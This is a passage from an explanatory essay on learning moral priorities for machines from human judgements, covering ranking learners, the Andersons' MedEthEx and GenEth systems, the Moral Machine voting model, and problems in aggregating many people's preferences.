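Forced answers can create another problem when learning a ranking. In another test, the simulated people, when undecided, chose using their most important feature that clearly favoured one option. The program then gave too much weight to their top feature in 38 of 40 runs. Flanigan and Si's result suggests that a questionnaire without an "undecided" option could make people seem more lexicographic than they are.

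### When planning limits the questions

A planning system can't ask about every combination of features, because some combinations don't correspond to any plan that reaches the goal. With the hospital robot's three original routes, there are only three pairs to ask about. If a nurse prefers the ward plan to the two-door plan, and the two-door plan to the lift plan, then unfairness ranks above lying, and lying ranks at least as high as danger. Asking about the remaining pair, the ward plan and the lift plan, can't show whether lying and danger tie, because the nurse would prefer the ward plan in either case.

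To find out which combinations are possible, the program can add each one to the planner's goal. For example, it can require a plan that delivers the medicine and includes a lie but no danger. If the planner proves that no such plan exists, the program can skip comparisons that require one. With ten features, it might have to solve 1,024 planning problems, and each could be slow.

Features that always occur together are harder to rank. If the only restricted door opens onto the busy ward, the robot lies in exactly those plans in which it also endangers someone. The gains on danger and lying are then equal in every comparison, so swapping the two features' ranks never changes a verdict. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes the general point for weighted models that the available options must be varied enough to produce the feature differences the learner needs.

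If the program notes only whether each feature is present, the 13 rankings now fall into two groups. Unfairness is alone at the top in three of them, and the other ten all lead to the same verdicts. The nurse's choice between a queue-jump and a dangerous lie shows which group contains the right ranking, and no further question can narrow down the rankings within that group.

This does no harm as long as the building stays the same, because all the rankings in a group lead to the same plans. But if the hospital adds a restricted door onto an empty corridor, the robot can lie without endangering anyone. The program then has to compare lying with danger, and the opinions it has already collected can't help.

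The program could ask about imaginary plans instead. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) constructs new questions, rather than choosing from a fixed list, with the aim that they be informative and that people can answer them with confidence. For a robot, a constructed question might describe a route that makes no sense in the building, and a nurse may not take it seriously. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) keeps comparisons realistic by asking clinicians to compare only outcomes that occurred in real patients. But real cases cannot separate features that have always occurred together. A designer could use real plans by default and keep imaginary ones for pairs of features that the planner cannot separate.

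Records of what people did have a similar weakness. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) studies learning from the options people chose, without a record of what they rejected, and derives a bound on the number of observations that grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. But people can choose only from what is available. Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, give the example of a poor graduate student who would rather drive but usually walks. They suggest using a planner to generate the alternatives the person could have chosen, then adjusting the observed frequencies to account for them. A log of the routes that ward staff ordered would need the same correction, since staff may have accepted queue-jumping only because the other lift was broken.

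Some moral concerns involve more than one plan. A nurse may not mind if the robot occasionally jumps the queue but may object if the same patients always lose out. Flanigan and Si prove that choices between options in a single case cannot identify the strongest concerns of this kind. To learn about these concerns, the hospital would have to ask staff directly or have them compare whole weeks of deliveries.

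## How have ethicists' judgements been used to learn moral priorities?

The hospital learner is a reconstruction, but since 2006 programs have learned moral priorities from experts' choices between actions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have taken this approach furthest. Their programs learn from a very small number of ethicists' verdicts, four in the earliest system and six in the best-documented example.

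### Duties without a fixed order

The Andersons build on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives an example. You have promised to clear your parents' gutters today, but a friend rings to say her car has broken down and you owe her a favour. You have duties to keep your promise, to help people and to return favours, but you can't fulfil them all at once. Ross left the decision to intuition, which a machine can't use. The Andersons therefore collected ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and had a program find a rule that reproduces them.

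MedEthEx (2006), a prototype adviser on medical ethics, learned moral priorities from ethicists' judgements about one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence). As Anderson, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), each action gets a whole-number score from −2 to +2 for each duty, where −2 is a serious violation of the duty and +2 is the greatest possible satisfaction of it.

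The dilemma has 18 possible cases on this scale. The program received the right answers to four of them, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The Andersons based the answers on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. The program learned from these examples that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal when it wasn't fully autonomous (because of an irrational fear, say) and accepting it would either do some harm or forfeit a large benefit. This rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

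Under the rule, any harm is a reason to challenge the patient, but a loss of benefit is a reason only if it is severe. Nobody had programmed that difference. The Andersons point out that it matches Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. This is good evidence that the program can extract a pattern from verdicts, but weaker evidence that the pattern is morally right, since the ethicists' verdicts already contained it.

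A second prototype, EthEl, applied the rule to reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and the duty values change as time passes. EthEl therefore respects a refusal at first and alerts an overseer only once the possible harm or lost benefit is large enough. A ranking of features could produce the same behaviour only if somebody wrote the time limit into an ethical rule.

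### From cases to a principle

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, turned to learning the features and duties as well, through a dialogue with ethicists. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a general tool that works this way. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and enters example cases, with the right action in each and the degree to which each feature is present. The program then infers the duties, for example by adding a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the right action.

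Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The table shows two of the six cases, with the duties in this order: prevent a collision, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy.

| Case | Take control | Don't take control | Right action | Difference in its favour | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Don't take control | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) |
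| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take control | (0, 2, −2) | (0, −2, 2) |

GenEth subtracts the wrong action's values from the right action's and uses the result as a positive example and its reverse as a negative one. The encoding of ranks similarly subtracts one plan's feature counts from another's.

What GenEth learns is a list of clauses, each of which sets a lower bound on every difference. An action is preferable if its differences meet all the bounds in at least one clause. The program finds the bounds by inductive logic programming, the kind of learning from examples that ILASP also uses:

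1. It starts with a single clause that has the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2). This clause accepts every comparison, including the reversed ones.
2. Given only case 1, it raises the bound on autonomy to −1. The clause (−2, −2, −1) still accepts (0, 0, 2) but now rejects (0, 0, −2).
3. Case 2 shows that this clause is wrong in both directions. It rejects the correct comparison, (0, 2, −2), and accepts the reversed one, (0, −2, 2).
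4. The program starts again and reaches the clause (−2, −1, −1), which rejects both reversed comparisons but covers only case 1. It then adds a second clause, (−2, 1, −2), to cover case 2.

The two clauses make an action preferable if it is at least one degree better on lane-keeping, or no more than one degree worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. Bounds of −2 have no effect because no difference can be lower than −2.

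In case 3, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The ethicist adds two duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, but the existing clauses already give the right answer. If two cases contradict each other, with identical values but opposite verdicts, the ethicist also has to make a change, either adding a feature that separates them or using a finer scale of degrees. In the nurse's case, this would be like adding the delay to urgent care as a feature. But the procedure treats both verdicts as correct, so an ethicist who has made a mistake must notice it and edit the case by hand.

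Anderson and Anderson chose inductive logic programming partly because ethicists agree on few verdicts, and they think it suits small sets of examples better than statistical methods do. With this method, the program can also show which clause decided a comparison and which of the ethicists' cases produced that clause. A driver who asks why the car took over could be told about the drifting car in case 2.

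Other researchers have used the same kind of learning for single actions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, start from a company's code of ethics, whose terms, such as "honesty", are too vague to apply directly. Their system receives five possible answers to a customer, three of them marked unethical. It collects all the facts it has about each unethical answer, replaces the specific answers with variables, and then looks for the shortest rule that still fits the examples. The resulting rule is that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan, such as "environmentally friendly", that is irrelevant to the question. In these examples, the answers that use sensitive slogans are the same ones that are irrelevant, so either condition alone would separate the five answers just as well.

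The system learns when an answer violates honesty, but it doesn't learn priorities, such as whether honesty matters more than something else. A similar method might still learn the ethical rules that a ranking relies on.

### Gaps in the driving principle

From all six driving cases, GenEth learned five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it is

1. at least one degree better at staying in lane; or
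2. at least one degree better at preventing a collision; or
3. at least one degree better at preventing imminent harm; or
4. at least one degree better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than one degree worse at preventing harm; or
5. no more than one degree worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

These clauses reproduce all six verdicts, but they can contradict each other in other cases. Suppose two actions differ only in that one is far more likely to end in a collision. Clause 2 makes the safer action preferable, but clause 5 doesn't mention collisions, so it makes the more dangerous one preferable too. None of the six cases was decided by collisions alone, and GenEth raises a bound only when a case requires it. A ranking can't produce this contradiction, because every feature has a rank and a sign, so an action that is better on one feature and equal on the rest is always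 preferred.

If two actions count as tied when the relation holds in both directions, ties are not transitive. Suppose three actions score 1, 0 and −1 on autonomy and are otherwise equal. By clause 5, the 0 action ties with each of the others, but the 1 action beats the −1 action. Anderson and Anderson describe the relation as transitive and propose using it to sort a machine's possible actions. A routine that sorts by comparing neighbours could leave the −1 action at the top.

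More cases would remove these particular faults, and the Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do. But a designer using this method would have to look for such gaps, whereas a ranking by definition can't have them.

### Degrees instead of ranks

The Andersons reject fixed rankings of duties on principle. In the discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson criticises the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots because they form a hierarchy, which makes the top duty absolute. She holds that any duty can be overridden by another in some situation. Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should take precedence when the robot has nothing pressing to do, but not when its user could come to great harm in the meantime.

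MedEthEx's rule has this structure. If the patient decided fully autonomously, autonomy wins even against serious harm. If not, any harm is enough to outweigh autonomy. Neither "autonomy above harm" nor "harm above autonomy" fits both halves of the rule. But a ranking can reproduce it if the designer divides the duties into features by degree:

| Rank | Feature counting against an action |
|---|---|
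| 4 | Challenges a fully autonomous refusal |
| 3 | Allows harm, or forfeits a large benefit |
| 2 | Challenges a refusal that isn't fully autonomous |
| 1 | Forfeits a small benefit |

It is hard to know where to divide each duty's scale before the learning starts, but GenEth can begin with a coarse scale and refine it when cases conflict.

GenEth's clauses can also express limited compensation. The nurse in the earlier example accepts one lie to avoid one danger, and one danger to avoid three lies. No ranking fits both choices, but a rule with two clauses does. Under this rule, a plan is preferable if it has at least one fewer danger and at most two more lies, or if it has at least two fewer lies. If one plan has one more danger and the other has two more lies, each is preferable to the other, which is reasonable because nobody has asked the nurse about that case.

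This kind of compensation has a limit because the clauses don't add duties together. Hooker and Kim (2018) overlook this in one objection in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits ten thousand other people. They argue that to forbid this, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. That would be true if the system used a weighted sum, but a clause can cap the permitted loss of autonomy however large the benefit. MedEthEx's rule already protects fully autonomous refusals in this way.

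The driving cases don't require any of this flexibility. A ranking with harm at the top, autonomy at the bottom and the other three duties between them, in any order, gives the right verdict in all six. Simple weights, such as 4 for harm, 1 for autonomy and 2 for each of the others, also do. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof, from their work on MedEthEx, that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. That may hold for the medical duties, but the six driving cases don't support the same conclusion.

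### What agreement with ethicists shows

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper describes 28 questions in each domain, but its total of 140 answers implies 28 overall.) The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five agreed on 17. Refused treatment was the most contested domain.

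The agreement figure comes from a test that was only partly independent of the project. GenEth had learned from 60% of the questions, and its principles always reproduce the cases they were trained on, so agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the verdicts the project started from. Only the remaining 11 or so questions test whether the principles extend to new cases. Two of these were about assisted driving, one involving mild speeding and the other a driver who brakes for a bale of hay. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist, the agreement is 95 out of 112, or about 85%, and the lowest agreement among the other four was 75%.

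The result suggests that the verdicts weren't one person's eccentric views. It can't show that they are correct, because a bias common to the profession would also raise the agreement. If ethicists in general gave too much weight to autonomy, for instance, the training cases and the test answers would both reflect it. The test didn't include patients or nurses, who might have answered differently. Agreement on verdicts also doesn't establish agreement on the underlying principle, since the ranking and the weights above give the same answers as GenEth's clauses in all six driving cases.

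Anderson and Anderson expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more directly. That would remove some misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier to pass, because a question that spells out the relevant features doesn't test whether the system's list of features matches what an ethicist would notice in a real case.

### Why ethicists, and which ones

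The Andersons rely on ethicists mainly because they think ethics, like any other discipline, has experts. In the 2011 chapter, they attribute this expertise to "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". In the discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson adds that most people are partial and inconsistent when they make moral decisions, and have a limited view of the factors involved. A machine that copied typical human behaviour would copy these faults too.

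The Andersons also expect ethicists to agree on most of the cases that matter, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

Hooker and Kim doubt both the expertise of ethicists and the consensus among them. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and experiments have found that moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant circumstances. They also claim that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's, but their evidence for this is thin. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs, which is a different question from whether their judgements are sound.

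Their point about consensus is harder to answer. A machine can't always leave a contested decision to people, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the hospital robot stops at a restricted door while the ethicists debate whether it may lie, the patient doesn't get the medicine.

Choosing the experts already involves a moral position. A panel of utilitarians, who judge actions by their total benefit, would probably give autonomy less weight than a panel of Kantians, and a hospital would have to choose between them before collecting any verdicts. The Andersons also took a moral position by starting from Ross's view that there are several duties and none is absolute, which a strict utilitarian would reject.

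They reply that the system shows where a disagreement lies. Two ethicists who give different verdicts on the same case must differ over which features are relevant, to what degree each is present, or how the features weigh against each other. GenEth requires them to state the features and degrees, so they can identify the source of their disagreement and discuss it.

In a case from the Andersons' work, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons say it should not. Hooker and Kim represent notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2), with the duties in the order harm, benefit and autonomy. But they deny that notifying violates autonomy, because it doesn't by itself prevent the patient from doing anything the patient planned to do. If autonomy is 0 for both actions, only the benefit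 differs, and the machine should notify. The two sides could agree completely on how important autonomy is and still reach opposite verdicts. A program given only the verdicts might wrongly infer that they had different priorities.

Locating the disagreement doesn't resolve it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation of autonomy, and the reply gives no reason why that should be an ethicist rather than a patient. Susan Leigh Anderson still thinks that ethicists should generally help to develop the principles, but she has since accepted a role for public opinion on matters such as what driverless cars should do when someone may die.

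## How are the choices of many people combined?

A program can combine many people's choices in two main ways. It can pool all the choices and look for the single ranking that fits them best, or it can learn a ranking for each person and use the rankings as votes. Both methods work for five ethicists or a million members of the public, but they can produce different routes for the hospital robot, even if everyone answers every question without a mistake.

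### Pooling everyone's opinions

The program combines people's opinions by passing them all to the same MaxSAT solver as before, as if they came from one person. The solver returns the ranking that violates the fewest opinions.

Suppose every member of staff answers one question about each pair of features, such as "one danger or one lie?" A ranking violates one opinion each time a person puts a pair in the opposite order. The solver therefore applies Kemeny's rule, a voting method that picks the ranking with the fewest such disagreements across all voters. Few voting rules produce a whole ranking. Of the eleven that *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) considers, the only ones besides Kemeny's that do so copy one voter's ranking.

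Combining people's choices can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose three nurses roughly accept danger > lying > unfairness > privacy, but one puts lying above danger, another puts unfairness above lying, and the third puts privacy above unfairness. At least two of them agree with the original order on every pair, so it becomes the pooled ranking. It contradicts only 3 of their 18 pairwise opinions, but each nurse disagrees with it on one pair.

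The solver no longer matches Kemeny's rule if some people answer more questions than others, because it counts opinions instead of people. If ten nurses each say once that they would accept a queue-jump to avoid danger, and one porter says the opposite twelve times, the porter wins by 12 to 10. Dividing each opinion's penalty by the number of opinions that person gave prevents this by giving everyone a total weight of 1. However, a nurse's only answer, which may be a mistake, then counts as much as all 40 answers from a colleague.

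### When majorities run in a circle

Pooling can also fail to produce a single winner. In this example, each person has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Person | Ranking | Danger or unfairness? | Unfairness or lying? | Lying or danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | danger > unfairness > lying | danger | unfairness | danger |
| Ben | unfairness > lying > danger | unfairness | unfairness | lying |
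| Cleo | lying > danger > unfairness | danger | lying | lying |
| Majority | none | danger | unfairness | lying |

By two to one, the group puts danger above unfairness, unfairness above lying, and lying above danger. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities. Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings each violate 4 of the 9 opinions, and the other three rankings without ties each violate 5. Rankings with ties do worse, because a tie between two features matches none of the three opinions about them. So the best three rankings are equally good, but no two features are in the same order in all three. The solver has to treat 4 of the 9 sincere answers as errors.

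A vote on routes has the same problem. Suppose one route involves a danger, another a queue-jump and the third a lie. Two of the three people prefer the queue-jump to the danger, two prefer the lie to the queue-jump, and two prefer the danger to the lie. Whichever route the robot takes, there is another route that a majority prefers. If the program compares two routes and then compares the winner with the remaining one, the outcome depends only on which two it compares first.

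No voting rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) gives a plain statement of Arrow's theorem, which covers any vote that ranks three or more things. Applied to features, it means that a rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- No single person's ranking always becomes the result.
- If everyone puts danger above lying, so does the result.
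- The order of danger and unfairness in the result depends only on how people order those two.

Kemeny's rule does not satisfy the last condition. Suppose three people hold Ben's ranking, two hold Cleo's and two hold Ana's. Ben's ranking wins because it violates the fewest opinions, 8 of 21, so unfairness ends up above danger although four of the seven people disagree. If Cleo's two supporters then decide that lying matters least, their ranking becomes danger > unfairness > lying. The group's ranking becomes the same, so danger moves above unfairness even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

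### Voting on plans instead

A program that has learned a ranking for each person can also keep them all and hold a vote whenever the robot must choose a route. This can reverse the verdict of a pooled ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose three people disagree about the lift plan, which involves a lie and a queue-jump, and the ward plan, which endangers someone:

| Ranking | Preferred plan |
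|---|---|
| danger > lying > unfairness | lift plan |
| lying > danger > unfairness | ward plan |
| unfairness > danger > lying | ward plan |

The pooled ranking is danger > lying > unfairness, which contradicts only 3 of 9 opinions. With this ranking, the robot takes the lift plan, but two of the three people would have sent it through the ward. One of them most wants to avoid lying and the other unfairness, and the ward plan involves neither.

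Voting on plans respects what people want in the case at hand, but the robot's choice no longer has a simple explanation such as "danger outranks lying". The program also needs enough answers from each person to learn a separate ranking, which takes at least ten two-way choices when there are five features. Pooling can work with one or two answers per person if enough people take part.

### The Moral Machine voting system

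*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early system, which averaged models of individual people. The system used data from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The data set contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

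The system describes each outcome by 23 features, including whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as "female doctor" or "dog". It then works in three steps.

1. It learns a vector of weights βᵢ for each person i. If x and z are the feature vectors of two outcomes, the model assumes that the person prefers x with probability Φ(βᵢ · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The program picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.
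2. It averages the vectors of all N people: β̄ = (1/N) Σ βᵢ.
3. When the car faces a dilemma, it picks the outcome x with the highest score β̄ · x.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last step gives the result of a vote. They treat the averaged model as an electorate whose rankings vary randomly around the average. The highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Many common rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option a voter ranks below it. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose among these rules, but only because the averaging has already settled the disagreements between real people.

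The researchers tested the averaging by comparing the averaged model's choices with the winners of a Borda vote among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Replacing 1.3 million models with one therefore rarely changes the choice, but this comparison doesn't measure whether the individual models predict what people would choose.

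The individual models may well be poor, since each estimates 23 weights from only 14 answers. In simulations with ten features and five options, a vote based on learned weights picked the same winner as one based on the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per person, and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few. They point to a later project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, which involved a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

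### What weights allow that ranks do not

Averaging makes sense for weights but not for ranks. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all number their features 3, 2 and 1, every feature averages 2. If Ana instead uses 90, 7 and 2, which express the same ranking, the averages become 31 for danger, 3.7 for unfairness and 2.3 for lying. The group would then adopt her ranking, although nobody has changed their mind.

The size of a weight is supposed to show how much a person cares about a feature. If Ana cares about danger far more than anything else, her weights might be 10, 2 and 1, while Ben and Cleo use 3, 2 and 1 for their own orders. The average weights are 4.3 for danger and 2 for each of the other two features. Ana's strong concern puts danger first, and no cycle can occur because every plan gets a single score. A ranking doesn't record how strongly she cares, so it can't settle the case this way.

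Learned weights probably do not measure how strongly people care, though. In the Moral Machine model, larger weights make a person's choices more predictable. Someone who always answers the same way therefore gets larger weights, and more influence on the average, than someone who cares just as much but hesitates over the same dilemmas. If some set of weights fits all of a person's answers, doubling those weights makes the answers even more probable, so there is no finite best estimate. This will happen often with 14 answers and 23 weights, and the programmer's limit on the weights then helps determine how much each person counts.

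People could also exaggerate on purpose. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses the averaging method for two groups with different weights and finds that it isn't strategy-proof, meaning people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In some situations the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, and the majority group then gets its way in every case. Voting with rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences* describes the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

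### Protecting minorities

Suppose nine people hold the ranking danger > unfairness > lying and one holds the reverse. Pooling produces the majority's ranking, which violates 3 of the 30 pairwise opinions, all from the same person. A designer may reasonably want to spread the violations more evenly among people.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies rules that do this for collections of yes-or-no judgements, such as "danger outranks lying". Its MaxEq rule minimises the gap between the person whose judgements differ most from the result and the person whose judgements differ least. With the ten people above and no ties between features, it gives a compromise such as unfairness > danger > lying, which violates one judgement from each of the nine and two from the dissenter. The total rises from 3 violated judgements to 11, while the dissenter has only one fewer violated.

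If all ten people agree, any given ranking is equally far from all of them, so the gap is always zero and the rule would allow even the reverse of what they all want. A refinement prevents this by choosing, among the rankings with the smallest gap, one that minimises the largest distance from anyone. Both versions can be written as answer set programs, so the hospital's learner could use them with few changes.

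A voting rule can also let a minority decide some of the cases in a series. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applies rules of this kind to Moral Machine data, with a model for each country as a voter. It warns that averaging people's models can give minorities too little weight. If 40% of a hospital's staff rank lying as worse than danger, a proportional rule might let them decide about 40% of the deliveries on which staff disagree. But the robot would then sometimes lie to avoid a risk and sometimes take the same risk to avoid lying, which would be hard to explain to anyone it endangered.

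### One ranking for everybody, or one for each group

A designer can instead look for groups of people who think alike and learn a ranking for each. A simple method, again a reconstruction, starts with a few different rankings and assigns each person to the ranking that violates the fewest of their opinions. It then refits each group's ranking to its members' opinions and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

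With Ana, Ben and Cleo, one shared ranking violates four opinions, two rankings violate two, and three rankings violate none. Adding another group with its own ranking can never make the best possible fit worse, so a better fit to the same opinions doesn't show that the groups are real. To show that, the rankings have to predict answers that the program didn't use to learn them.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar alternation for sequences of actions, with weights instead of ranks. Each participant says which of two sequences better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. The program learns one scoring system for everybody from the answers about single values, and a set of weights for each group from the overall preferences. It then trains a way of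 behaving for each group by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and error. During this training, participants answer questions about the behaviour produced so far, because their first answers may not have covered situations that the learned weights lead to.

The participants in the tests were simulated. In one test, 15 firefighters weighed professionalism against saving lives at all costs, using five different sets of weights. In the other, 28 participants with 14 sets of weights judged a car by whether it reached its destination, respected pedestrians and avoided bumpy roads. Half of each participant's answers trained the program and the other half tested it. Over ten runs, the results were:

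| Method | Firefighters: groups found | Firefighters: overall preferences predicted | Car: groups found | Car: overall preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 4–5 | 96.8% | 4–6 | 90.8% |
| Existing method adapted to form groups | 2–4 | 92.2% | 5–9 | 89.0% |
| Earlier method without follow-up questions | 2 | 91.5% | 1–5 | 77.1% |

In the car test, the new method needed at most six groups to represent 14 sets of weights fairly well. But on average, the two most similar groups disagreed on only 4% to 5% of comparisons, and in some runs two groups with different weights produced the same behaviour. The tests have no baseline that deliberately fits one set of weights to everybody, so they don't measure how much the grouping itself helps. They also can't show whether real people choose by weighted sums, because the participants were simulated and all chose that way.

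In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the same researchers, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, learn separate weights for each participant. One of their simulations involves choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated and therefore harder to tell apart. The hospital learner has the same difficulty when every lie happens at a dangerous door.

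The group method assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which introduced the approach for single decisions, calls this shared meaning a "socially-agreed grounding". The assumption fails in cases like the patient who refuses a medicine, where the Andersons and their critics disagree about whether notifying an overseer violates autonomy at all. A program using this method could wrongly treat their disagreement as a difference in priorities and put the two sides in separate groups.

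Some evidence from real people suggests that dividing them into groups helps. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences* reports an earlier finding that grouping Moral Machine users by country made predictions more accurate. But it also notes that random dilemmas usually produce very similar preferences across countries, so it had to use dilemmas on which countries disagreed. Separate models for each group therefore probably matter in a fairly small share of cases. This evidence also concerns weights rather than rankings.

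Learning more rankings also takes more data. By the earlier estimate, one ranking of five features needs 93 random opinions for 10% error, so a separate ranking for each of four groups would need 372. A robot that serves the whole hospital still has to follow one ranking at a time. Separate rankings suit a machine whose choices affect only its owner, but a patient's personal robot that jumps the queue may overtake people from another group.

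### Experts choose the questions, the public answers them

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), experts decide which features are relevant and which conflicts between them need settling. The public then judges short cases built on these conflicts, and a program learns clauses like those of GenEth from the majority's choice in each case.

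Awad and colleagues demonstrated the idea with 16 Moral Machine dilemmas that varied the number, sex and age of the people in the road and whether they were crossing legally. About 1,200 people had answered these dilemmas about 15,500 times in total. Some dilemmas had as many as 1,800 answers, more than there were people, so some users must have answered the same dilemma repeatedly and been counted more than once. The users were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for real use.

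In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. In eight of them, this meant saving one person instead of two. A ranking with "kills someone who is crossing legally" at the top would therefore reproduce every majority verdict.

The researchers also ran an algorithm meant to state the public's policy as briefly as possible. In four dilemmas, the public's choice differed from that of an invented policy used earlier as an illustration, and the published calculation mistakenly uses the invented policy's choices there. The resulting clause sets no effective limit on legality, and in the first dilemma it accepts both the majority's choice and the opposite one. With the majority's actual choices, the algorithm would require the preferred action to be better on legality by the full difference found in the dilemmas, which amounts to "spare the legal".

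Taking the majority choice in each case before learning the ranking discards the size of the majority, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 95 to 5. Pooling everyone's choices keeps this information and tends to overrule narrow majorities when majorities conflict. But the majority method is easy for the public to check, since anyone can look up a case and see how people voted.

Experts also influence the result by choosing the features. The public can rank men against women, for example, only if the experts include sex as a feature. Awad and colleagues admit that experts' choices of features can be debatable and are often biased. They suggest letting citizens help choose the features, with experts screening the list, but leave the details to future work.

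### Can a majority be wrong about a priority?

One objection to all these methods is that a priority isn't right just because most people hold it. Most staff might let the robot deceive confused patients because those patients rarely complain. The program would learn that priority accurately, and the robot would treat those patients badly.

Combining many people's opinions can cancel out random errors, but not errors that most people share. Suppose a question has a right answer and each person independently has a 60% chance of giving it. A majority of 101 people will then be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed users to cancel out. That is reasonable for carelessness, but misinformation can lead most people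 to make the same mistake.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, strong emotion and bias among the sources of error in moral judgement. They propose predicting what people would say without these influences. They base this approach on the American judge Thurgood Marshall's argument that the public would reject the death penalty if it knew more about it. They say this correction doesn't impose an outside standard, because people already criticise one another for judging out of ignorance or bias.

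In the hospital, missing information is easy to correct. The program could tell staff how often speeding robots injure people and then ask the same questions again. Bias is harder to correct, because somebody has to decide which influences count as bias. In surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team, many people said that transplant centres should consider whether a patient has a record of violent crime when deciding who gets a kidney, though most kidney exchanges don't. Some would call this view a prejudice and others a legitimate concern about what patients deserve. A program can't predict the "corrected" judgement until someone has settled which it is.

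One reply to the objection is that people have a right to influence decisions that affect them, even if they sometimes decide badly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that the public pays for public hospitals, so it has some claim to have its values represented there. Awad and colleagues add that people find it hard to accept an authority's instructions on matters of life and death. They would use the public's preferences as a tie-breaker when policy experts can't agree, but keep experts in charge of the process to guard against the tyranny of the majority.

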